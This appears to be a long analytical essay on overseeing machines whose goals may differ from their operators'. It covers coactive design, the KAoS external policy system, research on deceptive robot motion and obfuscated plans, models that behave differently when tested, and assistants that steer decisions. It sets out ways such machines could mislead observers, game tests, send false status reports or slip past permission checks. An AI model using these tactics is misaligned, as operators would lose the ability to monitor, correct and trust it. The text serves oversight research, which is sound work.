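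| Subtask | Robot as performer | Operator's part | What if the robot prefers a faster finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the hose | Red | Does it | The robot has little to decide, although the operator sees through its camera |
| Position the hand | Yellow | Watches and corrects | The operator may catch a careless grasp, or take it for ordinary inaccuracy |
| Walk over flat, open ground | Green (assumed) | Attends to other things | The robot may cross the marked patch before anyone looks |

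A red cell means the designer must find another performer, an orange cell means a partner has to take part for the work to get done, and a yellow cell means a partner has good reason to watch. With a green cell, the partner no longer has that reason. Johnson and colleagues report that walks over flat, open ground placed relatively little burden on the operator because the system could work more or less by itself. Leaving the robot unwatched in such cases is a sensible way to save attention if it shares the operator's aim, but if it has another aim, the green cells are the most vulnerable, because the robot can do the most there and the operator has the least reason to check.

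The exposure can get worse when the operator cannot help. With a half-second delay, the operator could do little to help the robot balance while it was stepping, so the team worked hard to make the walking algorithm reliable. This was the right response to the risk of falling, but it would also have made a robot with divergent objectives better at reaching the marked patch.

Exposure of this kind grows as machines improve, because more cells turn green. Johnson and colleagues would not accept that competent machines need less interaction. Slides on the method state that the more competent a machine is individually, the more it needs sophisticated collaborative skills, and that the approach works the same for robots, AI and software agents. But having those skills does not determine which objectives the machine will use them to pursue.

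The supporter's column has a similar gap. A robot may earn green as a supporter because it can find the shortest route faster than a person can, but the person then chooses only from the options the robot offers. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) asked "Who holds the power in this relationship?" when one party can filter the options and the other has no other way to learn what they are. They were arguing that levels of autonomy do not form a simple scale from low to high, and they did not pursue what a machine might do with that power. Three years later, the color codes still did not account for it.

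### Whether the method is neutral

Coactive design prompts designers to ask only who can do what. Johnson and colleagues write that the analysis identifies the available options without dictating which to choose, and a designer who worries about the robot's aims can add any check. But designers could do that without the method, and a method is useful because it prompts them to consider things they might otherwise overlook.

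The definition of interdependence gives the defender a better argument. Under this definition, one party can depend on another because it lacks a capacity, but interdependence can also arise because one party needs to regulate the other. Johnson and colleagues mention authority structures that permit or prohibit actions, and "external regulatory systems", which are devices that constrain or promote certain behavior. A gate around the marked patch would qualify, as would a rule enforced by separate software.

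So the theory allows for limits that do not depend on the machine's good faith, but the table includes no instructions for finding where they belong. All three guidelines for reading the colors concern capacity, so a green performer that needs regulating looks the same as one that doesn't. The designer has to identify the need for regulation some other way.

Johnson and colleagues quote the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, who wrote in 1959 that each member of an interdependent pair has some power over the other, which limits how far either can use its own power with impunity. Johnson and colleagues keep the insight that interdependence is about relationships but find the description too narrow because it covers only one type. Their broader definition does not mention power. In the invented example, the operator depends on the robot to reach the hose, but the table does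 not cover what the operator could do if the robot took the shortcut. Thibaut and Kelley's account would have given a reason to consider this.

The strongest argument for applying the ten challenges to a machine with divergent objectives rests on challenge 8, the demand for revisable plans, which the final version of the grasping script put into practice. If a robot has to stop before each step and show what comes next, the operator can prevent a bad step, whether it results from a poor grip or from an objective that differs from the operator's. This protection works even if nobody knows the machine's objectives in advance, an advantage that most of the ten challenges lack.

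The pause works only if the robot cannot skip it. It is external enforcement when software outside the robot's control releases each step, but another form of cooperation when the robot's own controller decides whether to wait. Fong's robot paused to ask for help when it was uncertain, so the operator relied on the robot to report its own uncertainty.

Small steps can also add up to an outcome that nobody would have approved as a whole. A route that bends slightly toward the marked patch at each stage may look reasonable every time, but by the last stage there may be no good alternative. Revising a step also can't undo permanent harm it has already done. Negotiation has its own risk, because while the operator can still change the plan, the robot can propose changes too.

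The operator must also be able to see what each step will do. In the contest, the operator could sense the world only through an interface that relied on data from the robot. The virtual hose exposed errors because the robot's position estimate had drifted while its sensor images remained accurate, so the two disagreed on the screen. A robot that could alter both could keep them in agreement. At a real disaster site, a camera on a pole would give the operator a view of the hose and the marked ground independent of the robot.

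## Rules enforced outside the agent: the KAoS policy system

A camera on a pole would show the operator that the robot had entered the marked patch, but it would not keep the robot out. Policies, which the 2004 list of ten team-player challenges recommends under directability, could. They are rules that people can impose on a running system without changing its code or "requiring the cooperation of the components being governed".

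Klein and colleagues adapted the list from their longer chapter on common ground. A June 2004 manuscript of that chapter has the same wording about cooperation, followed by three points. First, people can use policy to limit an agent according to how competent they judge it to be. Second, because policies are enforced outside the agent, "malicious and buggy agents can no more exempt themselves" from them than benevolent and well-specified ones can. Third, people can change a policy at any time, so they can correct a poorly performing agent's behavior immediately.

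The shorter, more famous article keeps the first and third points and leaves out the second. Both remaining points are about how well the agent performs, so someone who knows only this article could easily think policy is just a way to manage incompetent machines. Klein and colleagues may have cut the second point to save space, and a careful reader can still infer from the clause about cooperation that a policy would bind a hostile agent too.

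Jeffrey Bradshaw, who co-wrote both texts, had certainly thought about hostile agents. He helped develop KAoS, a policy system for software agents and robots sponsored by DARPA and NASA. *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, a 2003 account of the system by Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, opens with the warning that unchecked autonomy could do severe damage "in the case of buggy or malicious agents". It then lists threats including denial-of-service attacks, untrusted agents and information warfare, so the developers were probably thinking more of hostile code written by an enemy than of a machine whose training had given it the wrong objective. That difference matters little when a rule is enforced from outside the agent, as with the gate in the warehouse.

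### Policies and norms

Bradshaw and colleagues contrast policies with norms, the other main way of regulating agents at the time. In most norm-based systems, designers set the norms in advance or each agent learned and adopted them through its own deliberation, and incentives and sanctions kept agents compliant. A policy applies to an agent that has not consented to it and may not know it exists. Wherever possible, it also prevents harmful actions instead of punishing the agent afterwards.

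They draw the same contrast with earlier work by Weld and Etzioni, who had tried to give software agents something like Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. Weld and Etzioni built the safety conditions into the agent's learning and planning, whereas KAoS puts them in the infrastructure the agent runs on. If training distorts what an agent pursues, it may well distort a safety condition inside the agent too. A rule in the infrastructure can also be wrong, but not because the agent's training distorted it.

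Unlike the Basic Compact, KAoS does not require an agent to understand or accept the joint goals. Its developers wanted it to work with components that others had written without KAoS in mind, and they planned to add the necessary support to the underlying platform.

### How KAoS decides on a request

Human administrators write most policies, and trusted software can write them too. An ordinary agent cannot approve a change to its own rules unless someone has given it that authority. The early system stored policies in a formal language that few administrators could have read, and a graphical tool hid the code. By 2008, administrators could build a policy as an English sentence by filling in a template, according to *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management* by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues. The template names an actor or group of actors, the type of rule, the action it controls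 and any conditions on that action.

KAoS has two basic types of rule. An authorization permits or forbids an action. An obligation requires an action, or waives an earlier requirement, when a triggering event occurs. In one example from Uszok and colleagues, a radio operator must end a transmission after two hours.

The 2003 version handled authorizations as follows, in the description by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*.

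1. An administrator commits a policy, and KAoS checks it for conflicts with the policies already in force.
2. KAoS sends the policy to the guards, programs that are each responsible for one computing environment.
3. The guard finds an enforcer for the type of action concerned. An enforcer is a piece of software that can intercept that action, such as the sending of a message.
4. When an agent attempts the action, the enforcer intercepts it and draws up a description: which agent is acting, what kind of action it is, and details such as the destination.
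5. The enforcer compares the description with its stored policies and lets the action through or blocks it.

Enforcement is strongest when it is built into the operating system or the virtual machine (the software layer in which the agents run), because it then covers every program there, however the program is written. A weaker arrangement relies on developers to make a small change to their agent's code so that KAoS can govern the agent. Agents without the change can still run, but typically with very limited permissions.

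When an enforcer lacks some of the information it needs, such as where a message is going, KAoS assumes that any relevant prohibition applies and that any relevant permission does not. This cautious default means an agent gains nothing by leaving a detail out, but the agent might gain by giving a false one. In the 2008 version, an application could describe a planned action and ask a guard whether it was allowed. If the governed agent writes that description, the guard's decision relies on a self-reported signal, however strict the policy is.

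Obligations need different mechanisms because an enforcer cannot block a failure to act. Bradshaw and colleagues describe monitors that check whether an agent has met its obligations and respond to failures by diagnosing the fault, cutting the agent's permissions or recording the lapse with a reputation service. They also describe enablers, which help the agent meet an obligation or carry it out on the agent's behalf.

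### Submarine reports from Arabello

The standard example for KAoS comes from the Coalition Agents Experiment, an international project that modeled military coalitions in software. In it, the fictitious country of Arabello joins a coalition that is looking for a hostile submarine. Arabello owns a grid of underwater sensors, and a program called the Arabello Intel agent can report what they detect.

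Arabello's headquarters first prohibits all agents in its domain from sending messages to anyone outside it. But the coalition needs the sensor data, so Arabello's administrators add a higher-priority permission that lets the Intel agent send messages to coalition members if a content filter finds that the messages are about enemy submarines of a specified class. Reports on Arabello's own ships must stay within the domain.

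The two policies contradict each other, since the first forbids every outgoing message and the second allows some. KAoS leaves the higher-priority permission intact and trims the prohibition as little as it can. It treats each policy as covering a set of actors A, a set of destinations D and a set of contents C. With 1 for the prohibition and 2 for the permission, the part of the prohibition that survives is

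(A₁ \ A₂) × D₁ × C₁

(A₁ ∩ A₂) × (D₁ \ D₂) × C₁

(A₁ ∩ A₂) × (D₁ ∩ D₂) × (C₁ \ C₂)

where "\" means "except those in" and "∩" means "in both". Each line becomes a new prohibition. The first forbids every Arabello agent except the Intel agent to send anything outside. The second forbids the Intel agent to write to outsiders who don't belong to the coalition. The third forbids it to send coalition members anything that fails the filter. The same method works for policies with more than three properties.

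KAoS shows the administrator the result and, after approval, sends the new rules to the enforcers without anyone having to restart or rewrite an agent. On a 2003 desktop computer, committing a policy and resolving conflicts took a fraction of a second, although entering each new policy in the reasoning database typically took about ten times as long. Later versions mostly avoided the trimming. By 2008, a guard checked the policies in order of rank and followed the highest applicable one. If a new policy contradicted an existing one of the same rank, KAoS rejected it and suggested ways to fix the conflict.

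As an example of an obligation, Bradshaw and colleagues describe an agent that must report its status to its supervisor every five minutes. If the Intel agent also had this obligation, and its supervisor worked outside both Arabello and the coalition, the agent would have to send a message that the second prohibition forbids. KAoS can detect this kind of conflict too.

All three rules work well if the Intel agent is honest. But its training could have rewarded it for every sighting the coalition acted on, and it could have learned that a false sighting brings the same reward as a true one.

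| Rule | What KAoS can enforce | What still depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on other outgoing messages | The enforcer blocks them before they leave | Nothing, provided the enforcer covers every route out and the filter reads the content correctly |
| Permission to report enemy submarines | The enforcer checks the sender, the recipient and the subject | Whether there is a submarine |
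| Obligation to report status every five minutes | A monitor records whether the report arrived | Whether the report is true |

The prohibition works as the chapter claims. The agent cannot send an Arabello ship's position to the coalition, even if it would be rewarded for doing so, and whoever wrote the rule did not need to foresee that reward.

The obligation to report does not prevent false reports, because an agent can send a false report on time. An enabler keeps the agent from staying silent by querying its status every five minutes and passing the answer to the supervisor, but the answer still comes from the agent and could still be false. The sanctions could even help a dishonest agent, because a reputation service that records only missed reports would record nothing against an agent that sends false ones on time.

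KAoS could do better with information from outside sources. Uszok and colleagues gave the 2008 guards an interface to outside sensors and databases, so an administrator could in principle have a program compare the Intel agent's sightings with the raw sensor log. This comparison would be an independent measurement as long as the agent could not write to the log.

### What a policy cannot cover

In the 2003 system, the administrator's tool offered only actions for which an enforcer existed. This kept administrators from writing rules that nothing would carry out, but it also kept them from writing rules about actions that developers had not thought to intercept. The coalition's default widened this gap by permitting everything that no policy explicitly prohibited. Administrators could instead choose a default that the developers called a tyranny, which forbade everything that no policy explicitly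 permitted. This is safer against a machine with divergent objectives, but it also blocks some useful work. The default applies only when an enforcer intercepts an action and finds no policy for it, so even the stricter default does not stop actions that no enforcer intercepts.

Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each permitted. An agent's job may include reading a customer database and emailing outside addresses, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking the data. Checking each action separately would miss this. Uszok and colleagues acknowledged in 2003 that KAoS could not yet reason adequately about composite actions. By 2008, a policy could depend on an actor's earlier actions. One example denied access to anyone with two or more failed logins in the previous five days. A similar rule could forbid outside email after a database read. But someone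 has to recognize the dangerous sequence first, and the agent may have many more ways to combine its permissions than the administrator has time to consider.

The rules also depend on the person who writes them. Klein and colleagues wanted people to set an agent's bounds according to how competent they judge it to be, and much of the evidence for that judgment comes from the agent's own work and reports. A machine that cannot get past a prohibition may still be able to give the administrator reasons to relax it. Those reasons could be sound, as Arabello's were for opening a channel to the coalition, but they could also be selective or false, and the enforcers would apply the relaxed policy as strictly as the old one. Being able to change the rules in seconds lets an administrator fix a problem quickly, but it also lets a mistake spread just as fast.

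Some researchers wanted to take the person out of this step, so they explored "adjustable autonomy", in which systems alter their own policies as circumstances change. Klein and colleagues describe this as an automated way to "wiggle the bounds of the wiggle room". They expected the component that makes the adjustments to have its own limits of competence, and they worried about predictability. If the objectives may diverge, the governed agent might also be able to influence that component, for instance by supplying the data on which it bases its adjustments, and enforcement would then no longer be truly external.

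The enforcement layer, like any software, has faults. A developer who misunderstands how KAoS defines an action may write an enforcer that misses some instances of it, and a filter may misread a message. The developers intended KAoS to keep enforcing policy under attack or when components failed. Enforcers serve that aim by keeping local copies of their policies, so they still work if they lose contact with the central directory. According to Uszok and colleagues, the worst that can happen then is that the directory temporarily cannot send them updates. That delay is tolerable if an agent merely performs badly, but it may matter a great deal if an administrator has just discovered that an agent is pursuing a different objective and has tightened its rules, because the old permissions remain in force until the connection returns.

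The 2003 performance figures measure speed and give little indication of how the system would hold up against an agent looking for gaps. The applications reported by 2008 were more demanding. In one exercise, KAoS policies coordinated two people and five robots as they searched for an intruder on a Navy pier. The exercise tested coordination over a wireless network, but the adversary was the intruder, not any of the robots.

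### Permission checks on language-model agents

Developers of AI agents built on language models use a similar arrangement. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or sending an email, and separate software allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. As in KAoS, the check works without the model's agreement. Developers also write rules into the model's instructions, but these are closer to norms in Bradshaw and colleagues' sense, because they have an effect only if the model follows them. For example, a rule against contacting outside addresses is externally enforced if a network filter applies it, but not if it appears only in the model's instructions.

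A language model's actions are harder to govern than those in KAoS. The Arabello policies dealt with a known type of message, and an enforcer could look up its sender, destination and subject. A language model composes its actions as it goes, and a single permission to run commands may cover both listing the files in a folder and deleting them, so it is less obvious where to put the check. Narrow permissions constantly interrupt the work, but broadening them may allow actions that nobody had in mind.

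The model may also read web pages or emails from strangers while deciding what to do, and an attacker may have planted instructions in some of that text. Even an agent with no objectives that conflict with its user's can then act for the attacker. A block on outgoing messages works in that case too.

Asking a person to approve an action has the same weakness as relying on a person to write the policy, and the approver has much less time. A KAoS administrator could study a proposed rule before committing it, while someone supervising an agent may face dozens of requests in an afternoon. If the request shows the model's own summary of what it is about to do, the person is relying on the model's self-report. The permission software has intercepted the actual command, so it can show that instead.

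## Robot motion that reveals or disguises its goal

A person who doubts a machine's summary of its plans can watch what the machine does. As a robot arm reaches across a table, its motion alone reveals something about its target before it gets there, and how much it reveals depends on the path. Roboticists can compute a path that makes the target obvious early, or use almost the same calculation to find one that hides it.

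### Predictable motion and legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion, preferably early on.

Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot arm is reaching for the one on the right. The predictable path is a straight line, but a straight line to the other bottle would look almost the same for the first half of the reach, so a bystander cannot yet tell which bottle the arm will take. If the arm swings wide to the right, the bystander can tell much sooner, although the path is longer and might puzzle someone who already knew the target. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported their prediction that making motion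 predictable can conflict with making its goal clear early.

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that moderately exaggerating a robot's motion made its goal significantly easier for novices to infer. Greater exaggeration confused them and made them less sure of the robot's intent.

Researchers commonly require AI teammates to be predictable in the broader, team-player sense, although McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) note in *Controllable Complementarity* that few have tested how this affects a team's results. The work on motion shows a gap in this requirement. People judge a machine's predictability by comparing its behavior with the goal they think it has. If several goals would lead to the same behavior, the machine can behave as a person expects even when that person is wrong about its goal.

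### How an observer infers a goal

Dragan and her co-authors model the observer as someone who expects the robot to move efficiently. The observer has a list of candidate goals and asks of each one how wasteful the motion so far would be if that were the target. As Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, formulate it, the probability of goal G after a partial path is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(start) − C − V_G(current point))

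P(G) is the probability the observer gave goal G beforehand, C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G is the least cost of reaching G from a given point. The cost could be distance, time or effort. "∝" means "proportional to", so the observer works out the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by the total.

The exponent is the size of the detour with a minus sign in front. C + V_G(current point) is the lowest possible total for a trip to G that begins with the path already taken, and V_G(start) is what the trip would have cost by the best route. Take two goals that seemed equally likely at the start:

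| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Least cost from the start | 5 | 5 |
| Cost so far | 3 | 3 |
| Least cost from the current point | 4 | 6 |
| Exponent | 5 − 3 − 4 = −2 | 5 − 3 − 6 = −4 |
| exp(exponent) | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| Probability | 88% | 12% |

A robot heading for A would have wasted 2 units, and a robot heading for B would have wasted 4. The observer therefore thinks A is about 88% likely, even if the robot is going to B.

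To mislead the observer, the robot must use at least 9 units on a trip that could have taken 5. The inference is reliable only if the robot has no reason to do this, and the formula has no term for a robot that has such a reason. It also gives no probability to goals missing from the list. The list is easy to write for two bottles on a table, but may not be for a trained system, because multiple goals can be consistent with the same training rewards (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025).

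### The same model in the opposite direction

A designer who wants legible motion looks for the path that makes the observer's probability for the true goal as high as possible along the way. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual score, an average of that probability over the whole motion with extra weight on the early part. For deceptive motion, Dragan and colleagues keep the observer model and minimize the probability of the true goal:

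minimize ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) dt

With only two goals, the probabilities add up to 1, so minimizing the probability of the true goal is the same as maximizing the probability of the wrong one. To hide that its goal is B, a robot moves legibly toward A for as long as it can. This complicates the case for legible motion. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier findings that legible motion can make people feel safer and trust a robot more, but early in a reach people cannot tell whether the motion points to the robot's true goal.

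Dragan and colleagues first asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. About two-thirds of the six people's paths exaggerated the motion toward the wrong goal. Another 14% switched between suggesting one goal and the other, 7% went plainly to the wrong goal first, and about 5% stayed ambiguous for as long as possible. Their model can produce exaggerated, switching and ambiguous paths if the designer changes what it optimizes.

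The researchers then showed 234 people recruited online a clip of the disc, stopped at one of three points, and asked each person to name the goal and rate their confidence. The deceptive paths misled people significantly more than a straight line did, and the computed path did almost as well as the animator's. Near the end of the computed path, however, 65% of viewers named the right goal. A path drawn by one of the novices, in which the disc hovered around the wrong goal before heading for the real one, misled people for longer.

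In a further experiment with 313 people, exaggeration was more deceptive than ambiguity, which was more deceptive than switching. The ambiguous disc moved straight up the middle, yet a surprising number of viewers were very confident that it was "clearly" heading for one goal or the other. Their confidence was therefore a poor measure of how much information they had received from the motion.

A robot arm with seven joints produced the same effect in a test with 120 people and two bottles. One person it fooled said the first movement "seemed like an inefficient motion if the robot were reaching for the other bottle". The formula uses the same reasoning, which would have given the right answer if the robot had moved efficiently. When the arm turned toward its real target, some viewers explained the turn away, for example as the robot adjusting the angle of its hand.

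### What people believed afterwards

The researchers also wanted to know whether people would realize that the robot had misled them on purpose. They had 12 people play a game in which the player had to guess which of two bottles the arm would take and grab it first. The arm moved directly in two practice rounds, once to each bottle, and then deceived the players in the next round.

Seven of the 12 participants thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two believed a programmer had scripted the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way, one of them because "it had to stretch its arm out". Those three had just watched the arm reach both bottles directly, although the researchers had moved the bottles slightly before the deceptive round.

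Ratings of the robot's trustworthiness fell significantly and ratings of its skill as an opponent rose. Both changes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the rise in ratings of how engaging the robot was did not. One player thought the robot had deceived him intentionally but trusted it as much as before because it had broken no rules. Others accepted that it had played fairly but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them. With 12 participants, the seven-to-five split gives only a rough estimate of how often people would notice.

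The more useful result for an operator is that some people made excuses for a robot whose path a program had computed to mislead them. Airline pilots make the opposite mistake when they suspect their flight computers of having intentions of their own, since the computers are following fixed rules. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) helps explain why both mistakes are easy to make. To infer an intention from an action, an observer needs to know something about what the agent wants and believes, and with AI systems both are often uncertain. An arm that swings to the left may have a different target, a wrong estimate of where the bottle is, or a joint that cannot bend the other way.

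### When the robot deceives repeatedly

Dragan and colleagues tested whether people learn from being deceived. Each of 51 participants watched six rounds. In each round they saw the first half of the disc's path, guessed the goal, and then saw where the disc went.

For one group, the disc always exaggerated its motion toward the wrong goal. This fooled everyone in the first round, but its effect had dropped sharply by the sixth, since people can infer the right goal from a robot that always points to the wrong one. For another group, the disc's motion was always ambiguous, and it misled people about half the time overall.

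The strategy for the remaining group came from game theory. The player gains a point for a correct guess and the robot loses one, and a wrong guess does the reverse. The player can exploit any fixed habit, so the robot's best strategy is to be honest or deceptive at random, with equal chances. The researchers had the disc deceive in the first round, when nobody expected it, and then follow the random strategy. The disc deceived in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and moved legibly in rounds 3 and 5.

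This strategy caused significantly more wrong guesses than either of the others. In the sixth round, people in this group still tended to believe what the motion conveyed, apparently because it had been honest in two earlier rounds. Dragan and colleagues expect that over many more rounds people would trust the motion only half the time and the strategy would lose its advantage over constant ambiguity, but six rounds are too few to show this. Participants had better feedback than many operators get, because they saw the true goal at the end of every round.

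### Plans for friendly and hostile observers

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, extend the idea of revealing or disguising a goal from motion to plans made up of separate actions, such as picking up a part or pouring an ingredient. They wanted one method for agents that need to inform a teammate or keep a secret from an adversary.

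The observer in their framework knows the possible actions and the candidate goals, but not which goal is the true one. It cannot see the actions themselves, only observations, and several actions can produce the same observation. After each observation, the observer works out every state the world could now be in. A plan that achieves the true goal is k-ambiguous if it leaves at least k candidate goals possible in the observer's final set of states, and j-legible if it leaves at most j.

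Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a robot that can assemble chairs or tables. Both have legs, so the robot can show that it is building a chair by starting with the seat or the back, or hide its goal for as long as possible by starting with the legs. The same search algorithm finds both kinds of plan. The designer changes only the test for whether a plan is finished and the estimate that guides the search.

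They demonstrated legible and obfuscated behavior on a Fetch robot that had to put sugar in a cup while a person watched. The other possible goal was to add salt. In the legible version, the robot asks the person to pass the container labeled as sugar, so the person is paying attention and can see what goes in. In the obfuscated version, the robot asks the person to stir and, while the person is distracted, pours from an unlabeled container. The person does not know that this container holds sugar, so they cannot rule out salt.

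Both requests would be ordinary teamwork in a kitchen. The ninth of the ten team-player challenges is for machines to manage people's attention, and this robot does so in both versions, for opposite purposes. The demonstration does not show how well the trick would work on people, because the researchers programmed the robot's model to treat a request to stir as making the person inattentive.

Their computer tests suggest that revealing a goal can be harder than hiding it. Obfuscated plans had to leave an observer with at least five possible goals, and legible plans with at most three. Legible plans took far longer to compute in two of the three test domains, averaging 204 seconds against 32 for stacking blocks and 383 against 56 for a robot carrying objects between rooms. In a storage domain they were quicker, at 14 seconds against 38. The planner found no legible plan for 4 of the 35 problems.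 Obfuscated plans were longer on average because they included what the paper calls "time-wasting" actions, which an observer who knew the efficient plan might notice.

The framework can also include pretend actions, which send the observer the signal of an earlier action when the agent has done nothing. The agent can do this only if it controls the signal channel, so the observer is relying on the agent's own reports.

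*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) deals with a friend and an adversary who watch at the same time. In its example, there are two packages at factory A and two at factory B, and a truck has to deliver two of the four, so there are six possible pairs. The friend has a barcode database that shows which factory each package came from, but the adversary cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the friend knows exactly which pair it is delivering, while the adversary cannot rule out any of the six.

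The trick works because the two observers have different sensors and the truck's planner accounts for what each can detect. If the adversary had the barcodes too, no plan could inform one observer and mislead the other. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) applies the observer model of Dragan and her co-authors to motion with several observers, so the same problem arises without packages or barcodes. An operator is therefore better off with a measurement that the machine's planner does not take into account, and should not assume that a plan that looks clear on the display looks equally clear from every angle.

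### What a good record can support

In all these methods, an action is evidence about a machine's goal only to the extent that the machine would have acted differently with a different goal.

Suppose an operator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the rescue robot that might cut across the marked patch has learned to prefer shortcuts. If a robot with that preference would take a shortcut in one run out of ten, whether or not anyone was watching, the probability of it completing 50 runs without taking one would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. After 50 runs without a shortcut, the operator can lower the estimated chance that the robot has this preference from 50% to about 0.5%.

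Now suppose the robot would take the shortcut only when the operator was not watching. The 50 watched runs would have been clean whichever goal it had, so the operator's estimate should still be 50%, and should remain there after 5,000 more watched runs. By then the robot would seem extremely predictable, and other operators would probably call it a good teammate because it had behaved like one in every watched run.

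Some good records are still useful evidence, because a machine can behave differently when watched only if it can detect some difference between watched and unwatched runs. The flight management system that deleted altitude constraints could not detect such a difference and had no objective that would have made detecting it useful, so its record in a simulator was good evidence of what it would do in flight. The problem arises with machines capable enough to detect the difference. Failures also remain informative, because an operator would learn a great deal from seeing the machine take even one shortcut.

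### Tests with learned systems

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the condition formally for language models. The model's behavior may depend on the conversation so far and also on a signal z, which can be anything correlated with being under test, such as the style of the questions. Two hypotheses about what the model is pursuing, θ and θ′, are indistinguishable under a test if

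P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of results D that the test could produce

When that holds, no analysis of the results can separate them, although they may lead to very different behavior elsewhere. This can happen even if the signal is weak and the model is not scheming. The model may behave differently under test only because tests look different from ordinary use, and the test alone cannot distinguish this explanation from scheming.

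Santos-Grueiro also built an example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, using only standard supervised training. The model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the context only implied one. Because the training was designed to produce this behavior, the experiment shows that such a model can exist, but not how often one would arise by accident.

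The paper argues that outside observation alone cannot in general solve the problem, and that evaluators need information about the model's internals. That may be too pessimistic if evaluators can remove the signals that reveal a test. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) suggests testing at unpredictable times and in ways the system cannot detect. If this works, the system's behavior under test is representative of its behavior in general, and a clean record counts as evidence again. Such testing gets harder as systems get better at detecting tests. Asking the model what it intends doesn't avoid the difficulty, because its answer is also behavior under test.

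Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested a learned deceiver against a learned observer. The deceiver is an agent that crosses a grid to a destination it is supposed to hide. The observer is a neural network first trained on honest paths. In each round, the observer sees the beginning of the agent's path and predicts the destination. It then receives the whole path and the true destination and updates itself, while the agent sees the observer's prediction.

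Earlier methods of deceptive planning failed against this observer, much as constant exaggeration stopped working on people. An agent that only adjusted after each round kept falling behind the observer. Cao and colleagues added a slower level of learning, which uses several rounds of feedback to find a starting strategy that anticipates how the observer will change. They report that the resulting agent kept deceiving the observer without taking much longer routes. The tests used simple grid worlds and no human observers, and the agents deceived because the researchers trained them to.

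Learning from experience was therefore not enough to protect the observer, even though it received the correct answer after every round. The operator of a real machine usually sees whether the task got done but may never find out what else the machine was trying to achieve.

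## Assistants that steer people toward the wrong decision

A robot arm can mislead an observer only through the way it moves. An assistant that reads records and answers questions can mislead in more ways, because its operator may know the problem mainly from its summaries. Such an assistant would gain more influence over the operator by meeting three of the ten team-player challenges: modeling teammates (2), reading their signals (6) and helping direct their attention (9).

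Klein and colleagues describe an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called that person. A machine that met the three challenges could have spared him the call, because it would have detected who had missed the event and alerted them. A machine with the same ability could withhold the alert if its objectives were better served by leaving someone uninformed.

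Suppose a fleet manager is deciding whether to keep a truck in service, and an assistant summarizes the inspection records for her. The brakes are sound, but one vibration reading suggests a worn wheel bearing. If the developers scored the assistant on how many trucks stayed on the road, it could learn to use all three abilities against her.

| Challenge | Assistant that shares her aim | Assistant scored on trucks in service |
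|---|---|---|
| 2 (adequate models) | Knows she is unfamiliar with bearings, so explains the reading | Knows she is unfamiliar with bearings, so leaves the reading unexplained |
| 6 (interpreting signals) | Sees that she is in a hurry and saves the decision for later | Sees that she is in a hurry and asks for approval now |
| 9 (attention management) | Puts the vibration reading first | Opens with the brakes and lists the reading near the end |

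Every statement she reads could be true, so checking the assistant's facts one by one would not expose the problem. The pilots who overlooked their lost altitude constraints had similar trouble, even though nobody had designed their display to mislead them.

In 2004, few machines could infer their operators' mental states. Klein and colleagues mention researchers who hoped to narrow this gap using physiological measurements. A language model can infer a good deal from the wording of a conversation, without sensors. The operator has no matching advantage, because people often work out what a teammate is thinking by consulting their own thought processes, and Klein and colleagues warn that this usually fails with machines.

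### How often people notice

Anthropic's *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton and colleagues, 2024) includes an early experiment on steering. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that language models can sabotage people's business decisions. Several later experiments measured both how far an assistant steered people and whether they noticed.

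In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. Each participant's assistant was neutral, had a hidden objective, or had both a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics.

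| Assistant | Financial: switched to a harmful option | Financial: switched to the best option | Emotional: switched to a harmful option | Emotional: switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for harmful switches in financial decisions, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the assistant that had a hidden objective, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

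The tactics made almost no difference to what people chose, but they may have made the assistant's hidden objective easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had the tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the objective. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives directly, so others may have been suspicious without saying so. Still, 86.8% of the people advised by the assistant with only a hidden financial objective called it helpful.

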